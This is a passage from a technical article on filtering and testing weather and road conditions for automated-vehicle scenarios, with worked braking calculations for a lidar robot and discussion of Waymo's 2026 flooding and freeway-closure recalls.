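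Doing the checks in this order reduces the work. The engineers can check occurrence and fit using only descriptions of the domain and the scenario. For the path test, they need to know how the vehicle works, and to check coverage, they need to know which other conditions are still on the list.

### Zhu's rules for compatibility

Zhu has worked out the fit test in the most detail. Her check at the functional level has two parts, the compatibility check and variance control, with rules for five layers of a scenario:

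| Layer | Compatibility check: what the scenario must contain | Variance control: what must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Road | The layout, lanes and markings that the condition needs | The driving rules that apply to other road users |
| Traffic infrastructure | Any permanent sign or traffic light that the condition needs | Other road users' paths and the rules that apply to them |
| Temporary changes | The sign, light or marking that the condition alters | Other road users' paths and the rules that apply to them |
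| Dynamic objects | A road user whose fixed features matter, or room for a new one | The speed, position and manoeuvres of existing road users |
| Environment | No requirement | The scenario's weather and time of day |

The rules treat a road user's fixed features differently from its actions. A tester may not add an unusually tall pedestrian to a scenario without pedestrians, because height is a fixed feature and a road user with that feature must already be in the scenario. The tester may add a jaywalker, because jaywalking is an action. If no one in the scenario performs the action yet, the tester should add a new road user and not change the existing ones.

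Zhu applied the rules to three candidates for her car-following scenario. A hidden right-of-way sign failed the compatibility check because the scenario has no traffic signs. Roadworks in the middle of the lane failed variance control because the car in front would have driven into them. Only the overtaking car passed, and she then derived the ranges of position and speed for it.

In a larger trial, she checked 12 conditions against 16 scenarios. Of the 192 possible pairs, 94 were compatible, so the rules removed about half. A condition that does not fit one scenario stays in the catalogue and can be tested in another. For example, a hidden right-of-way sign does not fit the car-following scenario but can be tested at a junction. If a condition fits none of the nominal scenarios, the catalogue of scenarios may be incomplete.

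The rules leave room for interpretation, because whether roadworks stay on the list depends on where the tester imagines the obstacle. In the larger trial, Zhu accepted roadworks in a similar car-following scenario, as a beacon in the lane. This is consistent if the beacon stands between the two cars, after the front car has passed it, but the same placement might have kept roadworks on the list in the smaller trial.

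The rule on weather is also hard to apply because, read strictly, it would forbid adding snow to a scenario that specifies clear weather, as Expósito Jiménez and colleagues do with their robot. Their method requires the tester to let the added condition change the weather. Zhu acknowledges that her rules rest on expert judgement and may be biased. She suggests measuring how similar a scenario is to the original after the condition is added.

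### Scenarios from outside catalogues

Developers can also use scenarios from outside sources, such as accident records, regulations and shared databases. France's transport ministry explains how to handle them in *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2022), its guidance for services that run on a predefined route or in a predefined zone. Scenarios from the developer's own analysis are certain to suit the service, but they carry a risk of "myopia", because the developer may overlook what lies outside its own view of the system. Outside scenarios are more varied, but the developer has to screen them against the system, its domain and its intended use.

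Screening includes studying the route, which can add conditions to the list as well as remove them. If the route has no tram tracks, a developer can remove the catalogue's tram scenarios. The developer may also find a hedge that hides children leaving a school, which no general catalogue would mention. DGITM lists unusual road geometry, obstructed views and places where collision-causing events accumulate among the risks that a route analysis can reveal.

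DGITM is more cautious about discarding scenarios that engineers generate by combining descriptions of roads, manoeuvres and hazards. These should always go into the later analysis of frequency and severity, even if someone labels them "implausible" or their consequences "not serious". Engineers generate them to reduce the number of unknown scenarios, and deleting the strange ones early would defeat that purpose. Keeping them with a label also lets later readers see what the engineers considered and disagree with their judgement.

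The ministry's guidance also offers some support for the coverage test. If a developer gets a vehicle approved using the harshest reasonable conditions in its domain, the developer has less to demonstrate again for each new route. These conditions could include the weather of northern regions and the poor visibility at junctions in dense southern cities. But the developer has to disclose these choices so that others can check whether they cover the new route.

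### The robot's list

The table applies the four tests to eleven candidates for the lidar robot. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues describe its one-way road only briefly, so we assume that the road is outdoors, in use all year and fenced off, with no trees, tunnels or traffic signs. The robot, with the same sensors and software, then moves to a city, where its nominal scenario is a two-way street with trees, parked cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The entry on heavy fog follows the group's analysis, and the other entries are illustrations.

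| Candidate | One-way road | City street |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | Kept: the lidar may report droplets as objects | Kept |
| Light fog | Removed (coverage): heavy fog is on the list | Removed (coverage) |
| Black ice | Kept: the robot needs more room to stop | Kept |
| Dark object that reflects little laser light | Kept: the lidar may detect it late | Kept |
| Worn lane markings | Removed (path): the robot does not use markings | Removed (path) |
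| Sticker on a traffic sign | Removed (occurrence): there are no signs | Removed (path): the robot does not read signs |
| Glare from oncoming headlights | Removed (occurrence): there is no oncoming traffic | Removed (path): the robot has no camera to dazzle |
| Tunnel exit | Removed (occurrence): there is no tunnel | Removed (fit): this street has no tunnel, though others in the city may |
| Low branch over the lane | Removed (occurrence): there are no trees | Returns: the software may treat the branch as an obstacle |
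| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | Removed (occurrence): there are no pedestrians | Returns: the parked car hides the pedestrian from the lidar |
| Oncoming cyclist on the wrong side | Removed (occurrence): there are no cyclists | Returns: the cyclist and the robot approach each other |

Three of the eleven candidate conditions remain for the one-way road and six for the city street. Engineers remove the sticker and the headlights from the one-way road's list because neither can occur there. Both can occur in the city, so removing them from that list depends entirely on what the engineers know about the robot.

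The robot's specification also doesn't account for the movement of the pedestrian and the cyclist. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues set the obstacle's speed to zero in the robot's RSS formula because their domain contains only static objects. If the robot drives at 50 km/h and a cyclist comes towards it at 15 km/h, they approach each other at 65 km/h, but the formula would calculate the minimum distance as if the cyclist were standing still.

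A condition removed from the list can still affect the robot indirectly. For example, the robot does not use lane markings, but if they are worn on a two-way street, a human driver who cannot see the centre line may drift into its path. The engineers can leave worn markings off the list only if the list includes the drifting car.

### Every removal is a safety claim

When engineers remove a condition, they are claiming, without testing, that it cannot make the vehicle behave dangerously in this domain. If they remove headlight glare, for example, they are claiming that no headlight emits enough light at the lidar's wavelength to disturb it. That may well be true, but someone who knows the sensor should confirm it.

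The path test is the most troubling because engineers can trace a path only if they already understand how the condition might affect the system. The scenario tests are meant to find unknown weaknesses, but if a condition acts through one, engineers can't trace its path and the filter would discard it.

How serious this is depends on the system. The robot's software is fairly simple, and developers can follow a signal from the lidar through the occupancy grid to the brake. This is much harder with a neural network that has learned from examples which features to respond to. Zhu's catalogue includes a trailer with a photograph of a person on the back, and a barrier whose striped shadow may confuse the detection of lane markings. An engineer who had never come across such a case might not see how a barrier could affect lane detection.

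The workshop results also suggest that lists remain incomplete. Only 15 of the 122 conditions came up in more than one scenario, so further scenarios would probably have produced new conditions, though Zhu takes the small overlap as a sign that her method analyses each scenario effectively. There was more repetition at a general level, since all the conditions fell into eight groups, such as occlusion and road condition. Zhu says a larger study would be needed to show whether new conditions eventually stop appearing.

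The filter should make conditions harder to remove than to keep. In the test budget that Zhu supposes, a condition that fits 50 scenarios takes up about 5,000 of a million runs, or half a per cent, which is minor compared with missing a hazard. Engineers should therefore remove a condition on the path test only if they can explain why each relevant part of the system is unaffected. If they merely cannot think of a path, they should keep the condition and give it a few runs. Abandoning the filter would not solve the problem, because a team that tested every condition on every road would spend much of its time on absurd cases and still miss the conditions that nobody had put on the list.

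As another check, Zhu proposes taking the scenarios she reconstructed from recorded drives and rerunning them without the objects that the filter discarded as irrelevant. If the car still fails, the traffic situation is the likely cause, and developers should examine the planning software. If the failure disappears, the cause probably lies among the discarded objects, and they should examine perception. Zhu could not carry out this check because the software from the original drives was no longer available.

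### Reopening the list

Engineers can correct a mistaken removal later if they have recorded the reason for it. The record should name the test the condition failed and the fact behind the decision. For example, a colleague can check "no part of the software reads traffic signs" after the next update, whereas "not relevant" is too vague to check.

In Zhu's example, a vehicle that takes its traffic signs from a map does not need tests with stickers on signs. If a new release adds a camera that reads the signs, a sticker could cause a misreading, so the condition goes back on the list. Such changes are frequent, and Zhu observes that developers can often change software faster than test teams can verify it. A record of reasons saves the test team from reconsidering the whole list after each release.

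The team can tell from the record which decisions to revisit. A new domain affects removals based on occurrence and fit, as the robot's move to the city showed, while a new sensor, algorithm or brake affects those based on the path test. Removals based on coverage need rechecking after either kind of change, because a different sensor may change which of two conditions is worse.

DGITM applies similar reasoning when an approved vehicle moves to a particular route. For example, the developer has already analysed hazards at junctions for the vehicle's approval. The developer needs to review them if junctions on the route are much more or less frequent than the approval assumed, if speeds there differ significantly, if different kinds of road users are present, or if something on the route blocks the view.

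Zhu keeps a condition in the catalogue even if the vehicle has passed every test with it, because the testers tried only a sample of the possible values and may have missed the dangerous ones. In the next round, testers can give the condition fewer runs or choose its values differently.

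## Should conditions outside the domain be tested?

The robot's domain has clear weather and dry asphalt, but Expósito Jiménez and colleagues add heavy snow, fog and rain to it. That makes sense if clear weather is only their baseline. It is less obvious how engineers should handle conditions that developers have deliberately excluded from a domain.

### Baseline or boundary

The group uses "domain" in two senses. In their introduction, they say the definition of a domain must include limits, for example on the state of the road, so the domain is a boundary. But when they build scenarios, they use "domain" to mean a baseline, the nominal scenario S₀.

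The relevance filter keeps snow on the list if clear weather is the baseline, but removes it if clear weather is the boundary of the operational design domain, because nobody has promised that the robot can cope with snow. An engineer who confuses the two might delete snow because the baseline is a sunny day, even though nobody has decided to keep the robot from operating in snow.

Engineers can avoid this by writing down both the baseline and the boundary. The robot's baseline might be clear weather and dry asphalt. Its boundary might be visibility of at least 200 m, rain of up to 7.6 mm an hour and no snow on the ground. (The figures for visibility and rain are the group's thresholds for heavy fog and heavy rain, used here as an example boundary.) Rain of 5 mm an hour then departs from the baseline but stays within the boundary, while heavy snow is outside both.

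### Performance, exit and fallback

Even a condition outside the boundary may need tests, because a test can check three different things:

| Test | What the tester checks | Condition inside the domain | Condition outside it that can still occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does the vehicle drive safely under the condition? | Needed | Not needed |
| Exit | Does it notice that it is leaving its domain? | Only to rule out false alarms | Needed |
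| Fallback | Does it reach a safe state afterwards? | Not needed | Needed |

Excluding snow from the domain therefore removes only the need for the performance test. All three tests are unnecessary only if the vehicle cannot encounter the condition, as with sun glare in a windowless depot.

The fallback test necessarily takes place outside the domain. Suppose a car's domain ends at a visibility of 200 m, and the car enters thicker fog at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s. Its software needs 5 seconds to be sure of the change, and the car then brakes gently at 3 m/s². Before it stands still, it covers

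27.8 × 5 + 27.8² / (2 × 3) ≈ 139 + 129 = 268 m

For those 268 m the car drives in fog that its developers have excluded from the domain, and there may be a stationary lorry ahead. The developers can make the car slow down as visibility falls, or they can set the visibility limit well above the level at which the sensors fail. Either way, they have to test beyond the limit to find out how much margin the car needs.

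The tester can still build these tests from a nominal scenario plus one condition, but now records how long the car takes to recognise the fog, how far it travels and where it stops. Runs just inside the limit, for example at a visibility of 250 m, show whether the car also stops unnecessarily.

### European and UN rules

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, sets out a minimum list of traffic scenarios that apply where they are relevant to the vehicle's domain. For example, a shuttle that never leaves town does not have to show that it can join a motorway.

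The regulation also requires the system to recognise the conditions and limits of its domain, respond when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate when it is about to leave the domain. The manufacturer chooses the limits, but they must be measurable. At a limit, the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop, and warn the on-board or remote operator. A manufacturer that excludes snow therefore does not have to make the vehicle drive well in it, but must ensure that the vehicle recognises it.

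The UN's draft general regulation on automated driving also requires a system to recognise the limits of its domain and to respond safely when it reaches them. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. A new UN regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after its adoption, so this one could not bind manufacturers until around the end of 2026. UN Regulation No. 157 has applied since 2021, but it covers only automated lane keeping with a driver who can take over.

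The United States has no federal approval of this kind. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls.

### Where does the domain end?

A vehicle can detect that it is leaving its domain only if somebody has defined where the domain ends. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that experts usually write this definition early in development and often leave it incomplete. The links between parameters are much harder to state than the range of a single parameter, which may be obvious. They consider some links almost impossible to define beforehand, such as those that depend on the weather.

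Suppose a car is safe at 130 km/h on a dry road and at 60 km/h in heavy rain. A domain written as two separate ranges, speeds up to 130 km/h and rain up to 10 mm an hour, also permits 130 km/h in heavy rain.

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, derive the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition that belongs to the domain becomes an anchor point, whose influence fades with distance. For a new condition x, anchor number i supplies a value αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, and the values combine as follows:

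α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others almost nothing, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the domain if the result reaches a threshold. If a condition known to lie outside the domain reaches the threshold, the algorithm reduces the influence of the anchors responsible until the condition scores below it.

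To set the threshold, the developers decide what share of in-domain conditions the system may wrongly reject. Even at one per cent, a car that stopped whenever the system rejected a condition would stop needlessly in about one in a hundred of the ordinary conditions it meets.

The group tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, so its value for cars is not yet known. The method also depends on what has been measured. If a fleet records the rate of rainfall but not the depth of water on the road, a passable underpass and a flooded one can look identical in the data, and no threshold will separate them.

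### Flooded streets

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had trouble with flooded roads throughout 2026. On 20 April, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May, the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. Testing only whether the car recognised the water would not have revealed the problem.

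Waymo responded on the same day by narrowing what the filing calls the "approved scope of operation" of all 3,791 vehicles. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This was an interim remedy while the company developed a final one.

In May, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle got stuck in water on a flooded road during a storm in Atlanta. Waymo said the vehicle "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026). According to Waymo's account in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own triggers could take effect.

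Heavy rain then flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one car was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that another stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the only passable lanes.

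It is unclear whether a flooded city street was inside Waymo's domain that morning, and the April restriction doesn't answer this because it concerned faster roads. Either way, the situation should be tested. If the street was inside the domain, the cars did not perform well enough. If it was outside, the car on Oak Street may have correctly recognised that it was leaving the domain, since it stopped at the water, and the problem was its fallback.

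A fallback test should therefore not count every standstill as a pass. Stopping kept the car on Oak Street out of the water, but it held up the traffic behind. The tester would see this only in a scenario with other vehicles and a passable lane that the car could block. A car that stops a few metres into the water should also get a different result from one that stops before reaching it.

### Closed freeway lanes

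Waymo also had difficulty with lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes the May events to the system failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A test with a closed lane and no other hazard could miss the second cause.

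Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a fallback for a car that has already made the mistake. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

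The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the new recall documents, which list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy, and its interim remedy was again to keep the cars off freeways.

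Excluding closed lanes from the domain would probably have helped very little. A car can respect that limit only if it knows which lanes are closed, and in at least some of these cases it did not. A list of planned closures helps, but workers can move cones and police can close a lane without notice. An engineer who left closed lanes out of the tests because they were outside the domain would not have tested whether the car could recognise a closed lane, which it needed to do to stay within the domain.

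### Restricting the domain as a remedy

Narrowing the domain is quicker than improving the vehicle, as Waymo's same-day change in April shows. But it removes the hazard only if the company or the car detects the condition in time, and if something then keeps the car away from it. Waymo's restrictions in 2026 relied on different signals, each with its own weakness:

| Restriction | Signal | Weakness |
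|---|---|---|
| Conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, from 20 April | Weather controls and maps | Water can rise before the controls react |
| Bay Area service, 18 November | Storm tracking and flooding on the day | Cars already on the road may reach the water first |
| San Francisco service, from 23 November | Forecast of heavy rain and very high tides | Also stops rides on streets that stay dry |
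| All freeway driving, November | Type of road | Also rules out freeways with every lane open |

According to San Francisco's mayor, cited in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026), Waymo agreed to pause service on 23 November before the storm arrived. A car that stays in its depot does not have to recognise a flooded street, and a car needs only its map to stay off a freeway. These restrictions are reliable because they do not depend on the ability the car lacks, but they are also broad, so a company loses rides.

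A narrower restriction lets the car drive in more conditions but requires a more capable detector. If a camera-guided car has to stop driving itself when fog thickens, and only the camera can detect the fog, the same weakness may impair both the driving and the decision to stop. A separate visibility sensor would provide better evidence that the restriction works. Official alerts are also independent of the car, but they can come late. If they arrived in time for nine storms out of ten, the car would still have to handle the tenth by itself, so the tests should include a storm with no timely alert.

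A restriction can also shift risk elsewhere. Waymo continued its rides on ordinary streets after the freeway ban, so some journeys that would have used a freeway presumably now pass more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. The engineers should check whether the new routes include conditions they had filtered out or tested in only a few runs.

Lifting a restriction requires testing the vehicle's performance under the condition the restriction excludes. California wants proof that Waymo's cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to its freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company plans to keep testing on the freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

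## What happens when snow, fog and rain are each added to an emergency-braking test?

The lidar robot in Expósito Jiménez and colleagues' example follows a simple rule for when to brake. Using the figures in their paper, a reader can calculate by hand how far snow could shorten the robot's view, or rain could weaken its brakes, before it hit the object at the end of the road.

### When the robot brakes

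The rule comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how much distance a car must keep so that it never hits the car in front. They assume a bad case. The front car brakes hard, and the rear car needs a moment to respond and speeds up during that moment. It then brakes, but only as hard as it can be relied on to brake. The minimum distance is

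d = [ v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f) ]₊

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear vehicle | 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) |
| v_f | Speed of the front vehicle | 0, because the object stands still |
| ρ | Response time | 1 s |
| a | Highest acceleration during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_r | Lowest braking rate of the rear vehicle | 5 m/s² |
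| b_f | Highest braking rate of the front vehicle | Not needed |
| [ ]₊ | A negative result counts as zero | |

The first two terms give the distance that the rear vehicle covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front vehicle's braking distance, which is zero here. For the robot, the formula gives

13.9 + 1 + 15.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 40.1 m

The robot therefore has to start its emergency stop when the object is 40.1 m away. (The paper contains the formula and the values but not this result or the other distances calculated from them below.)

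In the nominal scenario, the robot drives at constant speed until it brakes. It covers 13.9 m during the response time and 19.3 m while braking, or 33.2 m in all, so it stops about 7 m short of the object.

### The experts' analysis

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues analysed three conditions in detail. They rated severity from S0 (none) to S3 (high), and exposure, which is how often the condition occurs, from E1 (lowest) to E4.

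| | Heavy snow | Heavy fog | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Visibility below 500 m and more than 5 mm/h | Visibility below 200 m | More than 7.6 mm/h |
| Part affected | Sensing | Sensing | Braking |
| Effect | The lidar's range shrinks | The lidar reports fog droplets as objects | The robot needs more room to stop |
| Hazard | Collision with the object | Needless emergency braking | Collision with the object |
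| Severity | S2 | S1 | S2 |
| Exposure | E1 | E2 | E1 |
| Proposed remedy | Add radar | Improve object detection, add other sensors | Detect rain and adjust the RSS values |

These entries are expert judgements, and the paper reports no test results to check them against. The exposure ratings imply that heavy fog is more common than heavy rain, which is true only in some regions. The low severity rating for needless braking is reasonable when there is no traffic behind the robot, but otherwise a following car could run into it.

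The entry for snow is also incomplete because it omits ghost points, which can make the robot brake when there is no obstacle. A tester who adds snow should watch for both hazards.

### How far must the lidar see?

A collision becomes possible when the sensing range falls below the distance the robot needs to stop, as the group notes in one passage. In another, the group describes the problem with snow as a sensing range that doesn't exceed the distance to the object. That alone does no harm, because if the object is 100 m away and the lidar reaches 60 m, the robot detects the object a little later.

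At constant speed, that distance is 33.2 m. With a range of 30 m, the robot would hit the object at 5.6 m/s (20 km/h), and with a range of 20 m, at 11.5 m/s (41 km/h). With a range below 13.9 m, it would hit the object before the brakes took effect.

Snow counts as heavy once visibility falls to 500 m, about 15 times the range at which the robot fails. A successful run at 490 m would therefore provide no evidence about the snow that might cause a crash.

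Nor can the tester simply enter the visibility as the lidar's range. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a collection of simulated drives in fog, use the usual meteorological definition. Visibility is the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5 per cent of its value in clear air. Lidar light has to travel to the object and back, so the fog weakens it twice. In their model, the share of the light that survives the round trip is

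e^(−2αR), with α ≈ 3 / V

where R is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, both in metres. For an object 40 m away, 30 per cent survives at a visibility of 200 m, 9 per cent at 100 m and less than 1 per cent at 50 m.

Whether that is enough depends on the lidar and the object. In the fog measurements of *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), distance errors grew as visibility fell, and they were larger for targets that were further away or less reflective. In the same fog, a robot might therefore detect a white van in time but not a dark tyre. The formula is also meant for fog, and snowflakes need a separate model.

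### How hard must the robot brake?

Heavy rain affects the robot by wetting the road. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues say that wet asphalt lengthens the stopping distance, but not by how much. If it reduces the robot's deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², then at constant speed the robot needs 38.0 m to stop and still stops 2.1 m before the object. It collides only if deceleration falls below about 3.7 m/s².

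If the robot is speeding up when it detects the object, as the RSS formula allows, it would instead need 46.4 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s². It starts its emergency stop at 40.1 m, so it hits the object at about 7 m/s (26 km/h). The nominal scenario would miss this collision because it fixes the speed, so the tester needs a second scenario in which the robot accelerates.

Weaker braking in rain is an assumption, and it needs a friction value. A vehicle's maximum deceleration is its friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s², so the robot needs a coefficient of 0.51 for its normal braking and about 0.37 to avoid the collision at constant speed. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. At 0.6, the robot could brake as hard as before and the rain would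 make no difference. At 0.25, the paper's example value for a wet road, it would hit the object at 8 m/s (29 km/h). The tester cannot work out the coefficient from a rain rate of 7.6 mm an hour alone, because friction also depends on the tyres, the road surface and how well the water drains.

The same work gives an example of changing the rain but not the road. Vassilev and colleagues, working at the US standards agency NIST, calculate that a car with a one-second response time needs 25.84 m to stop from 30 mph (48 km/h) on a dry road and 50.72 m on a wet one. In their simulations, image-recognition models had to recognise a stop sign before the car reached its stopping distance, which the researchers kept fixed at the dry value of about 25.6 m so that only perception varied. That makes the runs easy to compare, but a model that recognised the sign at 30 m in the rain would pass even though,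 by the wet-road figure, the car could no longer stop in time.

The proposed remedy for rain is to change the values in the RSS formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that these values can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. If the robot detects the rain and assumes braking of 4 m/s², it starts its stop at 46.4 m and the guarantee holds again. At a friction coefficient of 0.25, it would have to start at about 66 m. It would also have to detect the object from that distance, in weather that may shorten the lidar's range.

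### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC), the distance to the object divided by the closing speed, measures how close a successful run came to failing. When the robot starts its emergency stop 40.1 m from the object, its TTC is 2.9 seconds. TTC falls as the robot gets closer and rises again once it has slowed enough, so testers often record the minimum. If a vehicle brakes at a constant rate b and stops at a distance g from the object, the minimum during braking is √(2g / b). For the robot in the nominal scenario, that is √(2 × 7.0 / 5), or 1.67 seconds.

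The table compares this run with others in which one value changes. The robot drives at constant speed in all of them.

| Change | Outcome | Minimum TTC |
|---|---|---|
| None (nominal run) | Stops 7.0 m before the object | 1.67 s |
| Sensing range 500 m | Stops 7.0 m before the object | 1.67 s |
| Sensing range 35 m | Stops 1.8 m before the object | 0.85 s |
| Sensing range 30 m | Hits the object at 5.6 m/s | 0 |
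| Braking 4 m/s² | Stops 2.1 m before the object | 1.03 s |
| Braking 3 m/s² | Hits the object at 6.0 m/s | 0 |

The run with braking at 4 m/s² would pass if the engineers accepted any minimum TTC above 1 second. But its minimum TTC is 38 per cent lower than the nominal run's, so weaker braking already has a clear effect. The run with a sensing range of 500 m shows no effect.

The nominal run is also needed for judging poor results. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GSRAIN*, added simulated rain to the camera images of a driving system called UniAD. In one scenario, the car drove at 10 m/s towards a stationary car 40 m ahead. It never hit the car, but its minimum TTC was very short:

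| Rain | Minimum TTC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.246 s |
| 1.2 mm/h | 0.263 s |
| 8.5 mm/h | 0.175 s |
| 12 mm/h | 0.253 s |

The car came just as close in clear weather as it did in rain of 12 mm/h, so the near miss in that rain doesn't show that the rain was the cause. The values don't rise or fall steadily with rain intensity. With only one value for each intensity, the lower value at 8.5 mm/h could be a real effect or chance.

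In another scenario, a car cut in 10 m ahead while both vehicles were travelling at 5 m/s. UniAD avoided a collision in clear weather and in 1.2 mm/h rain but crashed in rain of 8.5 and 12 mm/h. The same rain had very different consequences in the two nominal scenarios.

A condition's effect may show up in a measure other than TTC. In *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026) simulated a driver-assistance function approaching a moving car in fog and rain, and compared this with a run in which sensing was perfect. In the bad weather, the camera model lost the car ahead for short moments and estimated its distance incorrectly. The assisted vehicle's speed was almost the same in both runs, but its acceleration fluctuated noticeably in the fog and rain.

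### Braking for fog

The RSS formula gives no threshold for heavy fog, because the robot's response depends on how well its software separates droplets from objects. In the lidar model that Panwar and colleagues use, fog scatters some light back to the sensor. If this light is stronger than the reflection from an object, the lidar records a point in the fog and misses the object behind it. Fog can therefore cause both of the robot's hazards, needless braking and a collision, although the experts' table lists only needless braking.

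Radar would probably help. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data in their collection unchanged because fog droplets, which measure at most about 0.04 mm, are so small that they hardly weaken a car radar's waves, which are about 4 mm long.

TTC is a poor measure of needless braking. If the robot stops for a patch of fog 100 m before the real object, its TTC to the object never gets low, so the faulty run scores better than the nominal one. The tester should instead count how often the robot brakes when nothing is in its path.

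*Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, the 2024 follow-up by the same lead author, reports tests with increasing amounts of noise added to lidar data. No hazardous behaviour was recorded at noise densities of 0.15 and 0.30 per cent. From 0.75 to 2.99 per cent, the rate of hazardous behaviour was 1.00, but there were no collisions. Collisions occurred only at the highest density, 5.97 per cent. Judged by collisions alone, the function would have passed at every lower density.

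### Sweeping the intensity

To find where a named condition becomes dangerous, the tester has to sweep it, which means repeating the test with a more intense condition each time. The calculations show where small steps are worthwhile. For the robot, a tester could cut the sensing range from 60 to 45 m in one step and then continue in 2 m steps down to 25 m.

The 2024 follow-up also swept sensing range:

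| Sensing range | Rate of hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|
| 80, 60 and 45 m | 0 |
| 30 m | 0.66 |
| 20 and 15 m | 1.00 |

The hazard therefore begins somewhere between 45 and 30 m, and more runs in that interval would narrow it down. Calculation alone would have given a much higher threshold. A vehicle travelling at a constant 80 km/h, the paper's maximum speed, would need about 66 m to stop with the stated response time of 0.5 seconds and minimum braking rate of 4.5 m/s². Yet the researchers found no hazard at 60 or 45 m, perhaps because the vehicle braked harder than the minimum or drove below its top speed. A calculated limit can help in planning which distances to test, but it can't replace the tests.

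A sweep can also show which intensity contributes most to the risk. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* multiplies the rate of hazardous behaviour by its severity and by the probability of each sensing range. The risk is highest at 20 m, at about 0.0007, and drops to less than half of that at 15 m because the shorter range is rarer, although the harm is almost identical. The probabilities follow a simple exponential curve, so using local weather data could change the range at which the risk is highest.

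Stepping through rain intensities is harder on a test track than in a simulator, because the rain that falls may not match the setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from the CARISSMA outdoor rain facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm an hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm an hour. Rainfall varied even within their own 2.4 by 7.2 m rain field, where two possible test paths received the equivalent of 11.5 and 8.3 mm an hour. Testers should therefore measure the rain along the sensor's line of sight.

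Even an accurate rain rate leaves out much of what affects a sensor. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which a lidar received fewer points from its target as the rain got heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm an hour. The researchers who ran the experiment attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops. On real roads, most precipitation leaves visibility above 1 km, according to the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021). Poor visibility in rain comes mostly from mist and sheets of water, which do not depend on the rain rate alone. Tests that vary the rain rate should therefore also vary spray and road friction, each in its own series of runs.

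Results do not always worsen steadily, so the tester should not stop at the first failure or assume that every milder value is safe. Repeating each run several times, including the nominal one, shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

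## Why does adding one condition at a time help to find the cause?

In their first round of tests, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues add only one condition at a time "to better identify the cause and origin of the hazard". They don't explain why this helps, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. For the lidar robot and heavy snow, it runs as follows:

1. In the nominal scenario, the robot stops before it reaches the object.
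2. The second run differs from the nominal run only in the snow.
3. In the second run, the robot hits the object.
4. In this scenario, therefore, the snow made the difference between stopping and crashing.

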